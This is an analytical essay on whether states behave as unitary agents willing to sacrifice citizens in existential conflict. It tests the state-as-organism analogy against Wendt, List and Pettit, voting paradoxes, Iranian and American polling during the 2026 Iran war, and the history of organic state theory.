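# Do nations act as single agents? Comparing states with organisms to predict behaviour in existential conflict

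## What the claim says and which parts need testing

Writers on international politics often describe a state as if it were a person, with wants, fears and plans. Some go further and hold that a state really is an agent, larger in scale than the people in it and with interests of its own. They usually support this view by comparing the state to a living body. A body survives by shedding skin cells and killing its own infected cells to stop a virus from spreading. Similarly, a state drafts citizens, sends some of them to die at the front, and goes on existing. By this reasoning, soldiers are to the state what cells are to the body, so a state in danger may accept a war that most of its citizens would refuse.

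*Rethinking the State*, an online essay that a human author wrote with an AI system, states the idea clearly in response to the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. It starts from the ceasefire memorandum that American and Iranian officials signed on 17 June and the strikes that the two sides exchanged ten days later, and explains these events by arguing that threatened states "behave like organisms". It compares the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow sea passage out of the Persian Gulf, to a boundary where two immune systems overlap. The essay is weak evidence because it redescribes known events in biological terms. Had the ceasefire held, homeostasis (a body's return to a stable condition) would have fitted that outcome just as well. Another essay, *The other superintelligence*, similarly asserts that countries form complex goals whose details no individual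 fully knows, but it does not test the claim either.

### How people already talk about states

The habit of speaking about nations as single agents is much older and more common than the claim that they act as single agents. The headline of a Hürriyet Daily News report of 16 July 2026, *Tehran warns of ‘existential war’ with US, threatens regional infrastructure*, makes Tehran the subject of both verbs. But in the article, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, Iran's top negotiator, used the word "existential", while the joint military command threatened the region's infrastructure.

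Alexander Wendt (2004), in *The state as person in international theory*, observes that scholars of nearly every school talk about states as if they were persons, as do ordinary citizens, journalists and policymakers. When pressed on whether these "state persons" are real, most scholars in his experience call them a useful fiction, a shorthand for what the people involved do and say. But Wendt argues that states really do have intentions.

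Lay readers disagree on the same point. A reader of Tim Marshall's *Prisoners of Geography* noticed that the book often used phrases like "India wants" or "the Americans fear". On an online forum, the reader asked whether a state is an intelligent agent, or even a rational one, when its civilians, soldiers, businesses and ministries may have opposite goals. One reply cited realism, a school of thought that treats states as agents. Another cited *The Dictator's Handbook*, a book about how leaders stay in power. According to that reply, the book attributes many mistakes in the study of foreign affairs to treating states as agents.

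### The terms, with Iran as the example

One difficulty is that a country's name can refer to four things. The state is the lasting organisation that governs a territory. In Iran, it consists of the ministries, courts, armed forces and tax offices, and the seat at the United Nations. Wendt separates the state's actual control of its territory (internal sovereignty) from other states' recognition of it (external sovereignty). Taiwan has control without recognition, while Somalia was in the opposite position when Wendt wrote. The nation is the people, here the Iranians. The regime is the system of rule, which has been the Islamic Republic since 1979. The government is whoever holds office at the moment.

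A state, its regime and its leader can change separately. The 1979 revolution replaced Iran's regime, but the Iranian state continued within the same borders. The strikes of February 2026 killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, but the Islamic Republic survives, and Mojtaba Khamenei now holds his office.

Many Iranians draw the same distinctions. GAMAAN, a polling group based in the Netherlands, surveyed 31,450 people inside Iran online in June for *Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and 39-Day War* (2026). About 94% agreed with the slogan "Long live Iran". Only 13% chose the Islamic Republic as their preferred political system, and about 60% were satisfied that the war had weakened it. The American Foreign Policy Council cautions that the pollsters reached people through VPNs, which people use to get around censorship, so the sample may lean young, educated and urban. The gap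 between 94% and 13% would probably remain even after a large correction for this.

An agent is a system that has goals and beliefs and chooses actions that serve the goals in the light of the beliefs. Formal models of a rational actor demand rather more, and Wendt lists four properties:

- a single identity that lasts over time
- beliefs about the surroundings
- desires that are transitive, so that whoever prefers a settlement to a truce and a truce to war also prefers a settlement to war
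- rational choice, which usually means weighing the value of each possible result by its probability and taking the option with the highest total

A unitary actor is a state that a theorist treats as one decision-maker with one set of preferences, whether or not the theorist believes it is one. Similarly, an economist can forecast a household's spending quite well by treating it as a single buyer, even if the couple disagree about what to buy. Calling a state an agent is a stronger claim, because it means that the state actually has goals and beliefs.

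Combining many people's preferences into a single set is harder than it looks. Econlib, an economics website, objected to how Henry Kissinger wrote about society because social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences, casts doubt on viewing society as a big individual with citizens for cells and the leader for a brain. Suppose a country has three equal factions. The doves prefer a settlement to a truce and a truce to war. The waverers prefer a truce to war and war to a settlement. The hawks prefer war to a settlement and a settlement to a truce. Two of the three factions then favour a settlement over a truce, two favour a truce over war, and two favour war over a settlement. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each faction's are consistent. Real states break such cycles by giving someone the final decision, and the resulting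 "preference" may depend on who that is. *Hierarchical Agency*, an essay on AI safety, argues more generally that there is still no good mathematical description of an agent composed of other agents.

The last term, existential conflict, means a conflict in which at least one side believes that its state, regime or people may cease to exist. Ghalibaf called the fighting of July 2026 an "essential and existential war with America", but hardly any American official would call it existential for the United States. Officials also have a reason to use the word when they do not quite believe it, because it signals to the enemy that they will not give way.

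It also matters which of the three things is in danger. In a telephone survey of 1,000 Iranians in September and October 2025, 84% thought Israel had started the war of June 2025 at least partly in the hope of sparking a rebellion against the Islamic Republic (Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay, 2025, *Iranian Public Opinion Soon After the Twelve-Day War*). A successful rebellion would have ended the regime, but the Iranian state could have continued under other rulers.

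### Four claims inside one

With these terms in place, the argument from the body divides into four claims:

- (a) A state has goals.
- (b) Those goals differ from its citizens' goals.
- (c) The state ranks the whole above the parts, as a body does.
- (d) It will therefore accept catastrophic risk, meaning a real chance of losing a large share of its population or the state itself, when its existence is at stake.

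None of the claims in the argument implies the next, though people who make it tend to reason as if each did.

A state's goals may simply be those of its people. In the 2025 telephone survey, nine in ten respondents called the missile attacks on Israel successful, four in five thought it very important to develop the missile programme, and only one in five favoured accepting European demands to prevent the return of UN sanctions. An Iranian state that kept its missiles and refused the demands was at that time pursuing the goals of most Iranians. By June 2026 opinion seemed to have changed. About 51% of GAMAAN's respondents denied that the missile programme had made the country safer, and 59% opposed building nuclear weapons, which a slim majority of the telephone sample had wanted. The regime's mass killing of protesters in January and a longer war came between the two surveys, and either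 could have changed opinion. The survey methods also differ. People who answer a stranger's questions on a landline in Iran may be guarded, and VPN users may be unusually hostile to the authorities. It is hard to say how much each of these factors contributed. Whether a state's goals diverge from those of its citizens needs to be measured for a given state at a given date.

Where they do diverge, the cause may have nothing to do with the good of the whole. *International realism and dictatorship* (2011), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, argues that even a victorious war is nearly always against the collective interests of a country's citizens. An autocrat gains from ruling more territory, while a citizen gains nothing comparable from living in a larger state. If that is right, a war of conquest is one part of the state using the other parts for itself, which in a body most resembles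 a tumour.

In democracies, too, policy can depart from majority opinion. A CBS News poll in June 2026 found that Americans wanted the Iran war to end and thought it had not been worth the costs. American forces were striking Iran again in July, and by September 54% of Americans opposed the military action, according to Navigator Research's *Six Months into the War with Iran, Opposition Hits a New High* (2026). This is not good evidence that the United States was putting its own survival above American lives, since its survival was not in question. Citizens also differ from cells in that, as Wendt points out, they can live on after their state has died.

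The step from (c) to (d) is perhaps the weakest, though it looks the safest. An agent that valued its own survival above everything else would have a strong reason to avoid any gamble that might destroy it. A patient with gangrene will accept an amputation but refuse an operation that is more dangerous than the disease. "The state puts its survival first" implies "the state will risk catastrophe" only if yielding is more likely to end the state than fighting is. Often it isn't, because there are other ways out. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, argues that many policies are compatible with a state's survival, so a wish to survive rules out rather little. Iranian officials' behaviour fits this argument. On 22 September, two months after Ghalibaf spoke of an existential war, they sent Washington a plan through mediators to end the war and reopen the Strait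 of Hormuz within seven days if the United States accepted their conditions, according to Xinhua's *Iran's supreme leader calls for meeting Tehran's conditions to end war* (2026).

Claim (d) can also be true when the other three are false. A dictator who expects to be hanged after a defeat may risk the whole population to avoid losing, or the people may prefer the risk of death to foreign rule. So a catastrophic war alone is weak evidence that a state acted for its own sake.

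### Anarchy and the three schools

The argument sounds more plausible for states than for football clubs or companies because states exist under anarchy, which in international relations means that no authority above them can make and enforce rules. When the memorandum of June 2026 broke down, each side accused the other of violating it, and no court could compel either to comply. A government that fears a neighbouring state cannot call the police, as a citizen could, so it has to rely on its own strength or on allies who may not come.

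Realists treat states as the main actors in world politics and assume they compete for power and security out of self-interest. Classical realists attribute this competition to human nature and neorealists to international anarchy, but both usually treat the state as a unitary actor.

Liberals explain a state's goals by which domestic groups influence its policy. They also argue that trade, shared institutions and elected government can make cooperation between states last even under anarchy. A liberal can accept that states have goals and still deny that those goals belong to anything beyond the people and groups who press for them.

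Constructivists argue that a state's interests and enemies develop from shared ideas and past dealings with other states, rather than being fixed in advance. Anarchy may therefore produce rivalry between one pair of states and trust between another. On this view, states might be agents without having a constant drive to survive at all costs.

ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, June 27, 2025 (On the Limits of Realism)* (2025), a post on a history blog, argues that realists have no reason to urge states to pursue their own interests if states already do so reliably. If states can do otherwise, then customs, morals and mistakes must have some influence, which brings realism close to constructivism. The comparison of states with organisms has the same difficulty, since nobody has to urge a liver to serve the body.

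### What would count for and against it

Kenneth Waltz, the leading neorealist, aimed to explain international outcomes and allowed that individual states often behave recklessly. John Mearsheimer, a fellow realist, replied in *Reckless States and Realism* that those outcomes depend heavily on what the great powers do, so a theory that cannot predict their behaviour is unlikely to predict outcomes reliably. The argument that states behave like organisms has to meet at least Mearsheimer's standard, since people use it to forecast what particular states will do. For example, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would sabotage any one state's bid for dominance in AI. Their prediction depends on states noticing a threat to themselves and acting on it.

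A usable prediction is that leaders who believe their state will lose its independence unless they fight will do so, even if most citizens would rather give in and the leaders could save themselves by giving in. Both conditions are needed. If most citizens want to fight, their wishes explain the war equally well, and if the leaders would lose their posts or their lives by giving in, so does their self-interest. It would count against the prediction if leaders surrendered independence to spare the population, fought on only as long as their own power was at stake, or stopped when the public turned against them. One such case would not refute the claim for every state, but a run of them among states in real danger would leave it with little predictive value.

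The prediction also has to be made before the event, because afterwards almost any act can be explained as self-preservation. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is an example. According to the University of Navarra's *Los estados son (casi) siempre racionales en política internacional*, a review of a book by Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato, Mearsheimer considered the invasion a fully rational response to NATO's enlargement that followed the logic of the balance of power. Rendall calls it daredevil aggression, and thinks realists explain such wars badly because they assume that states pursue security. A version of the claim that fits both readings would not have helped anyone predict the invasion.

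A sharper test would be an offer to Iran that ended the Islamic Republic but left the country independent within its present borders. The state would lose little. If the state is the agent trying to survive, the offer should be tempting once the fighting becomes dangerous enough. If Iran's rulers would accept catastrophic losses rather than take it, they would be fighting for the regime. A defender of the organism view could answer that the regime is the organism. But that would imply that the Iranian organism died in 1979 and a different one took over its ministries and army, and the claim would then be about regimes rather than states.

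## Testing whether a state can have goals of its own

Claim (a) is that a state has goals, and claim (b) is that these differ from its citizens' goals. Wendt accepts at least (a), and scholars still argue over his 2004 case for it. He thinks (a) could be true even if states were neither alive nor conscious.

### Wendt's argument that state intentions are real

Wendt asks why treating the state as a person helps so much in making sense of world politics if it is a fiction, and why nobody has replaced it with something more exact. Philosophers of science reason in the same way about atoms, arguing that theories that assume atoms predict so well that it would be a miracle if there were none. Wendt also relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom a system has intentions if observers can reliably predict its behaviour by supposing that it has them.

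The argument depends on how good the predictions are, and theories of state behaviour predict much less well than atomic theory. Realists still disagree about whether Russia acted rationally in 2022. People can also make good predictions using fictions. An engineer can use a loaded lorry's centre of gravity to work out whether it will tip over, although the centre of gravity is not a part of the lorry. "Iran wants" is a useful phrase because Iranian policy follows some pattern, but a handful of officials might produce that pattern.

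Wendt then has to explain how a state could have an intention when only people have brains. He uses supervenience, a relation in which lower-level facts fix the higher-level facts, although different lower-level facts could have produced the same result. For example, two people in the same brain state are in the same mental state, but people can share a belief even if their brains differ. On Wendt's account, two states whose members had identical intentions would likewise have identical state intentions, but the same state intention could also arise from different individual intentions. The American intention to invade Iraq could have survived the replacement of many of the people who held it. A state's intention therefore depends on its people but isn't equivalent to any list of what particular people want.

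He collects several objections to writing such a list. It would have to mention citizens, and being a citizen already presupposes a state. Some people carry out a policy they do not want because they fear punishment, feel solidarity or accept that they lost the vote. And nobody can wage a war or impose sanctions alone, so strictly speaking no individual can intend to.

Wendt argues that states engage in collective cognition, in which people divide up a mental task and jointly produce knowledge that none of them has alone. Edwin Hutchins described navigation aboard a US Navy ship this way, and Karin Knorr-Cetina described physics experiments involving hundreds of people, none of whom knows the whole procedure. Wendt thinks modern war works the same way. A pilot, a railway planner and a codebreaker each know part of it, and the state can fight even though no leader knows it all. He concludes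 that if a mind is simply a system that processes information, then states have minds.

Even if that is right, it concerns ability and leaves open whether a state has goals of its own. The firms that mine, smelt, machine and assemble can together produce a car that no single person could make, but few people would infer that the supply chain wants cars. Similarly, a state with a highly coordinated army might still fight only the wars that one leader chose.

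### Alternatives to Wendt's view

Robert Gilpin, a leading realist, wrote extensively about states competing for power, yet Wendt quotes him as concluding that "the state does not really exist". Arnold Wolfers, whose 1959 essay was for decades the only sustained treatment of the question, held that "state behaviour" can only mean the combined behaviour of people organised into a state. For reductionists like these, "Iran wants to control the strait" is shorthand for a description of commanders, ministers and the orders they give each other.

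Wendt considers the philosopher Michael Bratman's version of reductionism the most sophisticated. Bratman holds that a group intends to do something when each member intends that the group do it and knows that the others do too. This fits a small conspiracy better than a state of ninety million people, many of whom have no view on a given policy. But reductionists can easily explain the end of the Soviet Union, which came when enough people stopped acting as if it existed. Wendt agrees that group intentions are always open to this kind of renegotiation.

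Peter Lomas replied to Wendt in *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005). He argued that Wendt had set up a choice between two false extremes, a state that is nothing but individuals and a state that is a person, and had left moral criteria out of his idea of a person. Lomas also doubted that any state is ever the perfect corporate agent Wendt describes, and thought such a state would be suspect. The factual objection is more useful for prediction than the moral one. Real states contain rival ministries, disobedient generals and people who leak documents, so agency in a state is probably a matter of degree. The moral objection warns that a government can produce unity by silencing those who disagree. Wendt himself lists fascism, genocide and war among the possible harms of putting the state's claims above those of individuals.

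Other critics accept that the state is real but deny that it acts. Colin Wight took this position in the same 2004 exchange, and Franke and Roos (2010) develop it in *Actor, structure, process*. They call states "structures of corporate practice", meaning lasting patterns of rules and positions that people fill, and argue that only human beings act. Höne (2014), in *The State-as-Person in International Relations Theory*, similarly treats the state as a real social structure and its personhood as a metaphor, though one that people need to make sense of the state. Franke and Roos suspect that when Wendt credits a group with a result that no participant wanted, he has merely found an unintended consequence, like the traffic jam that forms when drivers all brake a little too hard.

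That is a good reply to the argument from success. But some groups, unlike a motorway, deliberately follow a rule in minuted meetings and reach results that no majority of their members wanted.

### Three officials vote on a war

Christian List and Philip Pettit based their theory of group agency on such cases. They define a group agent as an organised group whose judgements and goals nobody can infer one by one from those of its members. Suppose three officials agree that their state should attack a neighbour only if a threat is imminent and the war is winnable. They vote as follows.

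| | Is a threat imminent? | Is the war winnable? | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Official B | Yes | No | No |
| Official C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each official is consistent, but the majority is inconsistent because it affirms both conditions for attacking and opposes the attack. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) takes the pattern from court cases in which three judges must decide whether there was a contract, whether the defendant broke it and whether the defendant is therefore liable. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces earlier versions to Vacca (1922) and Guilbaud (1952).

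The decision depends on the procedure:

| Procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| Vote only on whether to attack | No attack |
| Vote on the two conditions and let logic decide | Attack |
| Keep the vote against attacking and give up one of the conditions | No attack, once the group has chosen which condition to deny |
| Require unanimity on every question | No agreed answer to anything, so no attack by default |
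| Let one official decide | Attack under A, no attack under B or C |

The officials could also adopt whichever consistent set of answers requires the fewest changes to the answers they gave. Here that rule produces a three-way tie, because adopting A's, B's or C's answers for the whole group means changing four individual answers in each case.

Pettit has a more extreme example, about workers who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment, and it also applies to war. If the officials add a third condition for attacking, that allies will help, and each official doubts a different condition, all three oppose attacking. Yet each condition still has two votes out of three, so a committee that votes on the conditions separately goes to war against the wishes of every member.

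A different voting rule can avoid the problem only by giving up some other requirement. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that when questions are logically connected, no rule can do all of the following: accept any consistent set of individual views, always produce a complete and consistent group view, count everyone equally, and decide every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question. Alexander and Morley object in *Accounting for groups* (2021) that these requirements describe neither how groups judge nor how they should. The objection weakens the theorem as a guide to real cabinets, but the table of votes doesn't depend on the theorem.

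Pettit argues that, unlike a committee that meets only once, a group with a lasting purpose cannot live with inconsistent judgements, because its past judgements commit it. He imagines a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September on whether to spend more elsewhere. Even if every member is consistent, the majority may vote yes in September, leaving the party with a programme that nobody can carry out. To stay credible, the party has to let its earlier decisions settle the later one, at least most of the time. States constantly face the same problem with treaties, budgets and guarantees to allies that earlier governments approved. Pettit says a group that holds itself to its own record in this way reasons as a group, and there is no good ground for refusing to call it an agent.

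This does show that a group's judgement can differ from its members' judgements without any mystical group soul. It also undermines one of Wendt's definitions, because two committees with identical opinions about the war can reach opposite decisions if their procedures differ. Members' intentions about the war therefore do not alone determine the state's. Wendt could repair the definition by counting members' acceptance of the procedure among the facts about them.

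But the example gives the group no goal of its own. The officials supplied the aim, to attack only when attack is justified, and all three shared it. The group added a way of combining their answers. Nothing in the procedure makes the committee want to last or value its own survival above the officials' lives, and a library could use the same procedure. Pettit says that a group's judgements and intentions usually stay within the narrow range of purposes its members share, and he counts states among his purposive groups. So the best philosophical argument for group agents supports (a) but leaves (b) doubtful.

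Officials may also vote against their own beliefs. *Groups as fictional agents* argues that List and Pettit's case fails when we analyse how individuals interact inside groups, and that the real agents are the individuals. Suppose B knows that the committee will vote on the conditions, and cares above all about preventing the war. B can then vote that no threat is imminent, despite believing that one is. The condition fails by two votes to one, nobody attacks, and the procedure has made no difference. The committee has now officially found that there is no imminent threat, although two of its three members think there is one.

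Strategic voting of this kind threatens the theory less when different people judge different conditions. In many states an intelligence service judges whether an attack is coming, a general staff judges whether the war is winnable, and neither formally votes on going to war. Analysts who have no say in the final choice have less to gain by lying, though ministers can still pressure them. How far a state's judgements are its own may therefore depend on how independent its intelligence analysts are.

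### Groups with no coherent goal

Majority voting can fail in the opposite way, by leaving a group with no settled preference. The majority preferences of the three factions, doves, waverers and hawks, run in a circle, which social choice theorists call a Condorcet cycle. If parliament first chooses between a settlement and a truce, the settlement wins and then loses to war. If it begins with a truce against war, the truce wins and then loses to a settlement. If it begins with a settlement against war, war wins and then loses to a truce. The option introduced last always wins, so whoever sets the order of votes decides whether the country goes to war.

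A rival could also exploit the cycle by offering each change in turn for a small concession. A majority would accept every offer, and after three rounds the country would be back where it started, having made three concessions. An observer who watched only the votes would conclude that the state was erratic or had been bribed.

Majority preferences cycle only when people hold an unusual mixture of views. If everyone can be lined up from dove to hawk and likes options less the further they are from their own position, the majority is consistent and sides with the person in the middle. In this country the hawks don't fit this pattern, because they want to win or get out, and so prefer a settlement to a truce. Many people feel that way about a long, inconclusive war, so cycles are more likely when a conflict drags on than in its first weeks.

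A group may not behave like a rational individual even if its members have orderly and stable preferences. Economists call an agent that makes rational choices in Wendt's sense an expected-utility maximiser. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that, under fairly mild assumptions, a group of such agents can itself be one only if its values are a weighted sum of its members' values. Suppose an army and a navy share a budget, and each cares only about how much it gets and values every extra million equally. Whichever has more weight in the sum gets the whole budget. If the weights are equal, the group is indifferent between all divisions, so the smallest bribe could move the whole budget.

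No army or navy would join on those terms. They would rather divide the money evenly or toss a coin, and an expected-utility maximiser can't prefer a coin toss to both of its outcomes. Each service also has a motive to exaggerate its needs. Coalitions therefore have good reason to adopt rules that are hard to cheat, such as letting one person cut the cake and the other choose, or giving each party in a government its own ministries. Such a rule can produce thousands of decisions without containing any goal, so a forecaster would do better to learn the rule than to look for the coalition's goal.

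The interests of the army, the navy and most coalition partners overlap more as an existential threat grows, because they would all lose if the state fell. They overlap much more on whether the state should survive than on how. A navy may sincerely believe that the state can survive only by a campaign at sea, and an army may believe the same about a campaign on land.

### Whose interest the national interest is

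Sceptics about state goals have a simpler explanation than cycles and coalitions. They hold that "the national interest" often means the interest of whoever holds power. In a 1952 essay on national security, Wolfers warned that such phrases may have no precise meaning and may let anyone give an attractive name to a policy they already favour. This could be happening in each example above. Whoever chooses whether the three officials vote on the conditions or on the attack in effect decides whether to go to war, as does whoever puts the last option to a divided parliament, but outsiders report that the state has decided.

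In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, Pettit rejects a view like this, which treats the group agent as a pragmatic fiction whose agency really belongs to a particular person or set of people. His argument is persuasive for a well-run court, where the judges are bound by rules that none of them could change, but less so for a state in which one person can dismiss the judges, choose the agenda and ignore the vote.

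Sceptics need not accuse anyone of bad faith. Officials who have spent their careers in a missile programme will probably believe that the nation needs missiles, and they may be right even when the public doubts it. For (b), it matters whom a policy serves when it departs from the citizens' wishes. It may serve the citizens better than they realise, serve the people in office, or serve the organisation itself, for instance by protecting its territory and revenue at the expense of both groups. Only the last would give the state a goal of its own, and officials could give a speech about the national interest in any of these cases.

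### The debate in 2026

Philosophers disagree about whether group agents exist. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, examines three arguments that List and Pettit give for them, from parsimony, supervenience and collective responsibility, and finds all three merely pragmatic or habitual. She describes groups as interdependent individuals who synchronise their behaviour. Tallant and Pouryousefi, in *From Trust to Corporate Agency*, defend the opposite conclusion. They argue that people speak and behave as if they trust corporations, and that trust, on most philosophical theories, makes sense only towards a moral agent. This is fairly weak evidence about corporations themselves, because people's habits of trust could be mistaken, just as their habits of speech could be.

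Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes an older form of the same dispute. Peter French argued in 1979 that a company's organisational chart and decision rules turn its employees' acts into decisions of the company. Manuel Velasquez answered that a company's actions always originate in its members, and that it has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. List, whom Fourie considers the most systematic recent defender of collective agents, applies his realism to firms, courts and states. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) goes further, arguing that suitably organised groups, like some AI systems, could have free will.

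Scholars of international relations also disagree. *The state, personified* (2026), the description of a June panel at the British International Studies Association (BISA), describes the unitary rational actor as central to the discipline, but says that describing states as persons with feelings remains controversial.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) is the most useful recent work for predicting what a state will do. It avoids the question of what groups really are and counts a group as an agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. The paper is mainly about networks of AI systems, and one of its examples is a learning program made of two parts. An "actor" chooses actions that a "critic" will rate highly, and the critic aims only to predict accurately the reward that will follow.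 Neither part aims at the reward, yet the two together behave as if they did. The example of the three officials could not show this kind of goal, which belongs to the whole but to none of its parts. A state might work in a similar way if officers sought promotion, ministers sought votes and firms sought contracts, and their combined actions tended towards gaining territory. Whether any state does so is a matter for evidence, since programmers designed the learning program to produce that result and nobody designed most states so carefully.

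Jørgensen and colleagues also require that a supposed agent behave differently in at least some different circumstances. Without this requirement, anything would count as an agent, because one could suppose that it is indifferent between all outcomes, which would make whatever it does rational. A state that would fight on whatever the odds, the losses or the terms on offer gives no evidence of pursuing a goal through its choices. Such evidence comes from seeing a state change course when circumstances change but its supposed goal stays the same.

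*Explaining collective agency* objects to treating a group as a black box in this way, and argues that an interpreter also needs to know the intentions of the members involved. That seems right for states, at least when leaders change. A state's behaviour under one ruler may predict little about its behaviour under the next, unless the interpreter knows how much of it was due to the first ruler.

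### Tests an observer can apply

**Consistency across changes of personnel.** Wendt points out that a group can keep its identity after every member has been replaced. An observer needs to check whether its aims last as well. The best test cases are policies that a new leader opposed before taking office. The United States failed this test with the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement, which Barack Obama's government negotiated and Donald Trump withdrew from in 2018. Mojtaba Khamenei's succession in Iran is a weak test because he is the previous leader's son and comes from the same ruling circle. Continuity can also mislead when circumstances stay the same, since two very different leaders may both fortify a border against the same hostile army.

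A related sign that an organisation has goals of its own is that it can remove its most powerful member. Kuipers (2012) argues in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* that Apple must have been a distinct agent from Steve Jobs because it was able to fire him in 1985. Kuipers concedes that the firing could also be described as a political struggle among senior managers. For states, the test at least separates those in which a cabinet, party or court can dismiss the leader from those in which only a coup or death can end the leader's rule. In the second group, "the state decided" will more often mean that the leader decided.

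**Correction of errors.** For Pettit, a system with beliefs must tend to give them up when it meets evidence against them, and must change what it does accordingly. The American government justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq largely by Iraq's supposed chemical and biological weapons. Its own inspectors reported in 2004 that there were no stockpiles. Officials accepted the finding, but the troops stayed until 2011. The weapons may never have driven the policy, or the invasion may have created new reasons to stay, such as the risk of civil war. An observer can tell which explanation is right only from what officials said to each other before the error came to light, which usually means waiting for the archives. In a current conflict, smaller errors are more useful as tests. A state that changes its tactics within weeks of a failed offensive, without a change of commander, has some capacity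 to learn that does not depend on one person.

**Keeping commitments that members would drop.** Britain finished repaying its 1946 loan from the United States in December 2006. This is weak evidence that a state can keep its word against its members' wishes, because default would have frightened lenders and so any prime minister had a selfish reason to pay. A stricter test needs a promise that has become burdensome, that most citizens and legislators would now abandon, and that no court or creditor can enforce. A guarantee to defend a distant ally often meets these conditions. Researchers can use polls and parliamentary votes taken before a crisis to see how many people would honour the guarantee, then compare this support with what the state does in the crisis. If the state keeps the guarantee only when its leaders want to, their wishes are enough to predict its behaviour.

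## Testing the comparison between a state and a living body

Claim (c), that a state ranks the whole above the parts, rests mostly on the organism analogy, which compares a state and its citizens to a body and its cells. Writers have made this comparison for centuries and have reached opposite conclusions about whether a state may sacrifice its people.

### From Hobbes to Lebensraum

Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by describing the state as an artificial man, larger and stronger than a natural one, that people build to protect themselves. In his comparison, sovereignty is the soul, magistrates are the joints, and reward and punishment are the nerves that move each limb to do its duty. Sedition is sickness and civil war is death.

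Even so, Hobbes did not treat subjects as cells. In the chapter *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, he derives their duties from the reason people set up a sovereign, which is to secure peace among themselves and defence against a common enemy. A man may disobey an order to kill himself. If ordered to fight, he may often refuse without injustice, for instance by sending a capable substitute, although the sovereign has the right to punish refusal with death. A man who has enlisted or taken a soldier's pay loses this excuse, and when the defence of the state needs everyone who can bear arms, everyone must help. The obligation lasts only as long as the sovereign can protect the subject. A prisoner of war may become the victor's subject in return for his life and liberty.

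The English philosopher Herbert Spencer, in *The Social Organism* (1860), thought Hobbes was wrong to compare society with the human body in particular and to think that anyone had designed society. Nobody ordered Lancashire to make cotton or Staffordshire to make pottery. Spencer found four likenesses between societies and living things in general: both grow, become more complex, come to depend on all their parts, and outlive the units that make them up. He also found four differences: a society has no definite shape, and its members are scattered, move about, and can all feel.

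Spencer played down the first three differences, but based a political conclusion on the last. He argued that an animal's other parts rightly serve the special tissue that does its feeling, but that a society has no consciousness of its own, so nobody may rightly sacrifice its citizens to a supposed benefit of the state. In the later *Principles of Sociology*, he wrote that there is "no social sensorium", meaning no common seat of feeling, and that society exists for its members. In the same books, Spencer also thought that labourers felt less than the educated classes, which shows how easily the comparison turns into a ranking of people. His friend, the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, preferred the image of a body under the authority of its brain.

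Spencer's argument concerns what a state ought to do, and a state might sacrifice its citizens anyway. The argument is still relevant to predicting what a state will do. Pain in an animal's foot reaches the brain that decides where to walk, but the people who suffer in a war are often not the people who decide whether to continue it. Those who suffer can affect that decision only by voting, protesting, deserting or rebelling.

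German writers applied the comparison to territory. In their *Introduction* to a journal issue on the subject, Klinke and Bassin trace this to Friedrich Ratzel, a geographer who had trained as a zoologist. In a 1901 essay, Ratzel described the state as an organism that struggles for Lebensraum, or living space, and treated war between states as a natural process. Late in life he thought it "a shame that there are not more wars".

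Rudolf Kjellén, the Swedish political scientist who coined the word "geopolitics" in 1899, turned Ratzel's ideas into a systematic theory. *On the genealogy of Lebensraum* (Abrahamsson, 2013) translates a 1916 passage in which Kjellén says that a modern state bears the loss of people more lightly than the loss of land, because the land is its body. This is an unusually clear version of claim (c), and it can be tested. Under the armistice of September 1944, Finland gave up about a tenth of its territory to the Soviet Union but kept its independence and its people, resettling more than 400,000 from the ceded areas. Other governments have sacrificed thousands of lives for a few square kilometres, so Kjellén's statement is at best true of some states at some times.

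The retired general Karl Haushofer tutored Adolf Hitler in geopolitics while Hitler was in prison writing *Mein Kampf*. The Nazis then used Lebensraum to justify conquest and ethnic cleansing in Eastern Europe, which discredited the organic theory of the state after 1945. But Klinke and Bassin note that the Nazis had changed the theory by treating the people or the race, instead of the state, as the organism that needed space. They add that Ratzel had argued against racial purity. Lundén (2025) finds in *Geopolitikens irrvägar* that Kjellén's reputation grew in Germany after his death in 1922 and waned once the Nazis took power. According to Wendt, the idea of the state as an organism originally belonged to the liberal Enlightenment. The theory's history is a good reason to distrust politicians who use it, but it doesn't settle whether states work like bodies.

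### Wendt's five features of organisms

Biologists do not agree on a definition of life. NASA's widely used definition, a self-sustained chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution, excludes mules because they are sterile. Wendt therefore compares states with organisms on five features that biologists roughly agree on.

Every state is an individual in the sense of being a bounded system with its own history. But the parts of an organism also live and die together, while citizens and their state need not. Spencer thought states and organisms were alike in that their parts can outlive the whole, because muscle fibres can still contract and the cells lining the airways can still beat after an animal dies. Those cells last only hours or days, though, whereas citizens can live out their lives after their state ceases to exist, and can found another.

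Organisation means that the whole makes the parts what they are. A piston taken out of a car is still a piston, but a leg cut off a rat dies. States fall between the two. Nobody can be a judge or a conscript without a state, but the same person can be a mother, a Catholic or a carpenter without one.

Wendt thinks homeostasis describes states well. An organism has a boundary with its surroundings and an internal structure that directs its parts to maintain that boundary. States guard borders, keep crime within tolerable limits, and often hold off decay for hundreds of years. But some universities have lasted longer than most states, and an organisation can persist simply because, at each moment, the people with power in it gain more from running it than from breaking it up.

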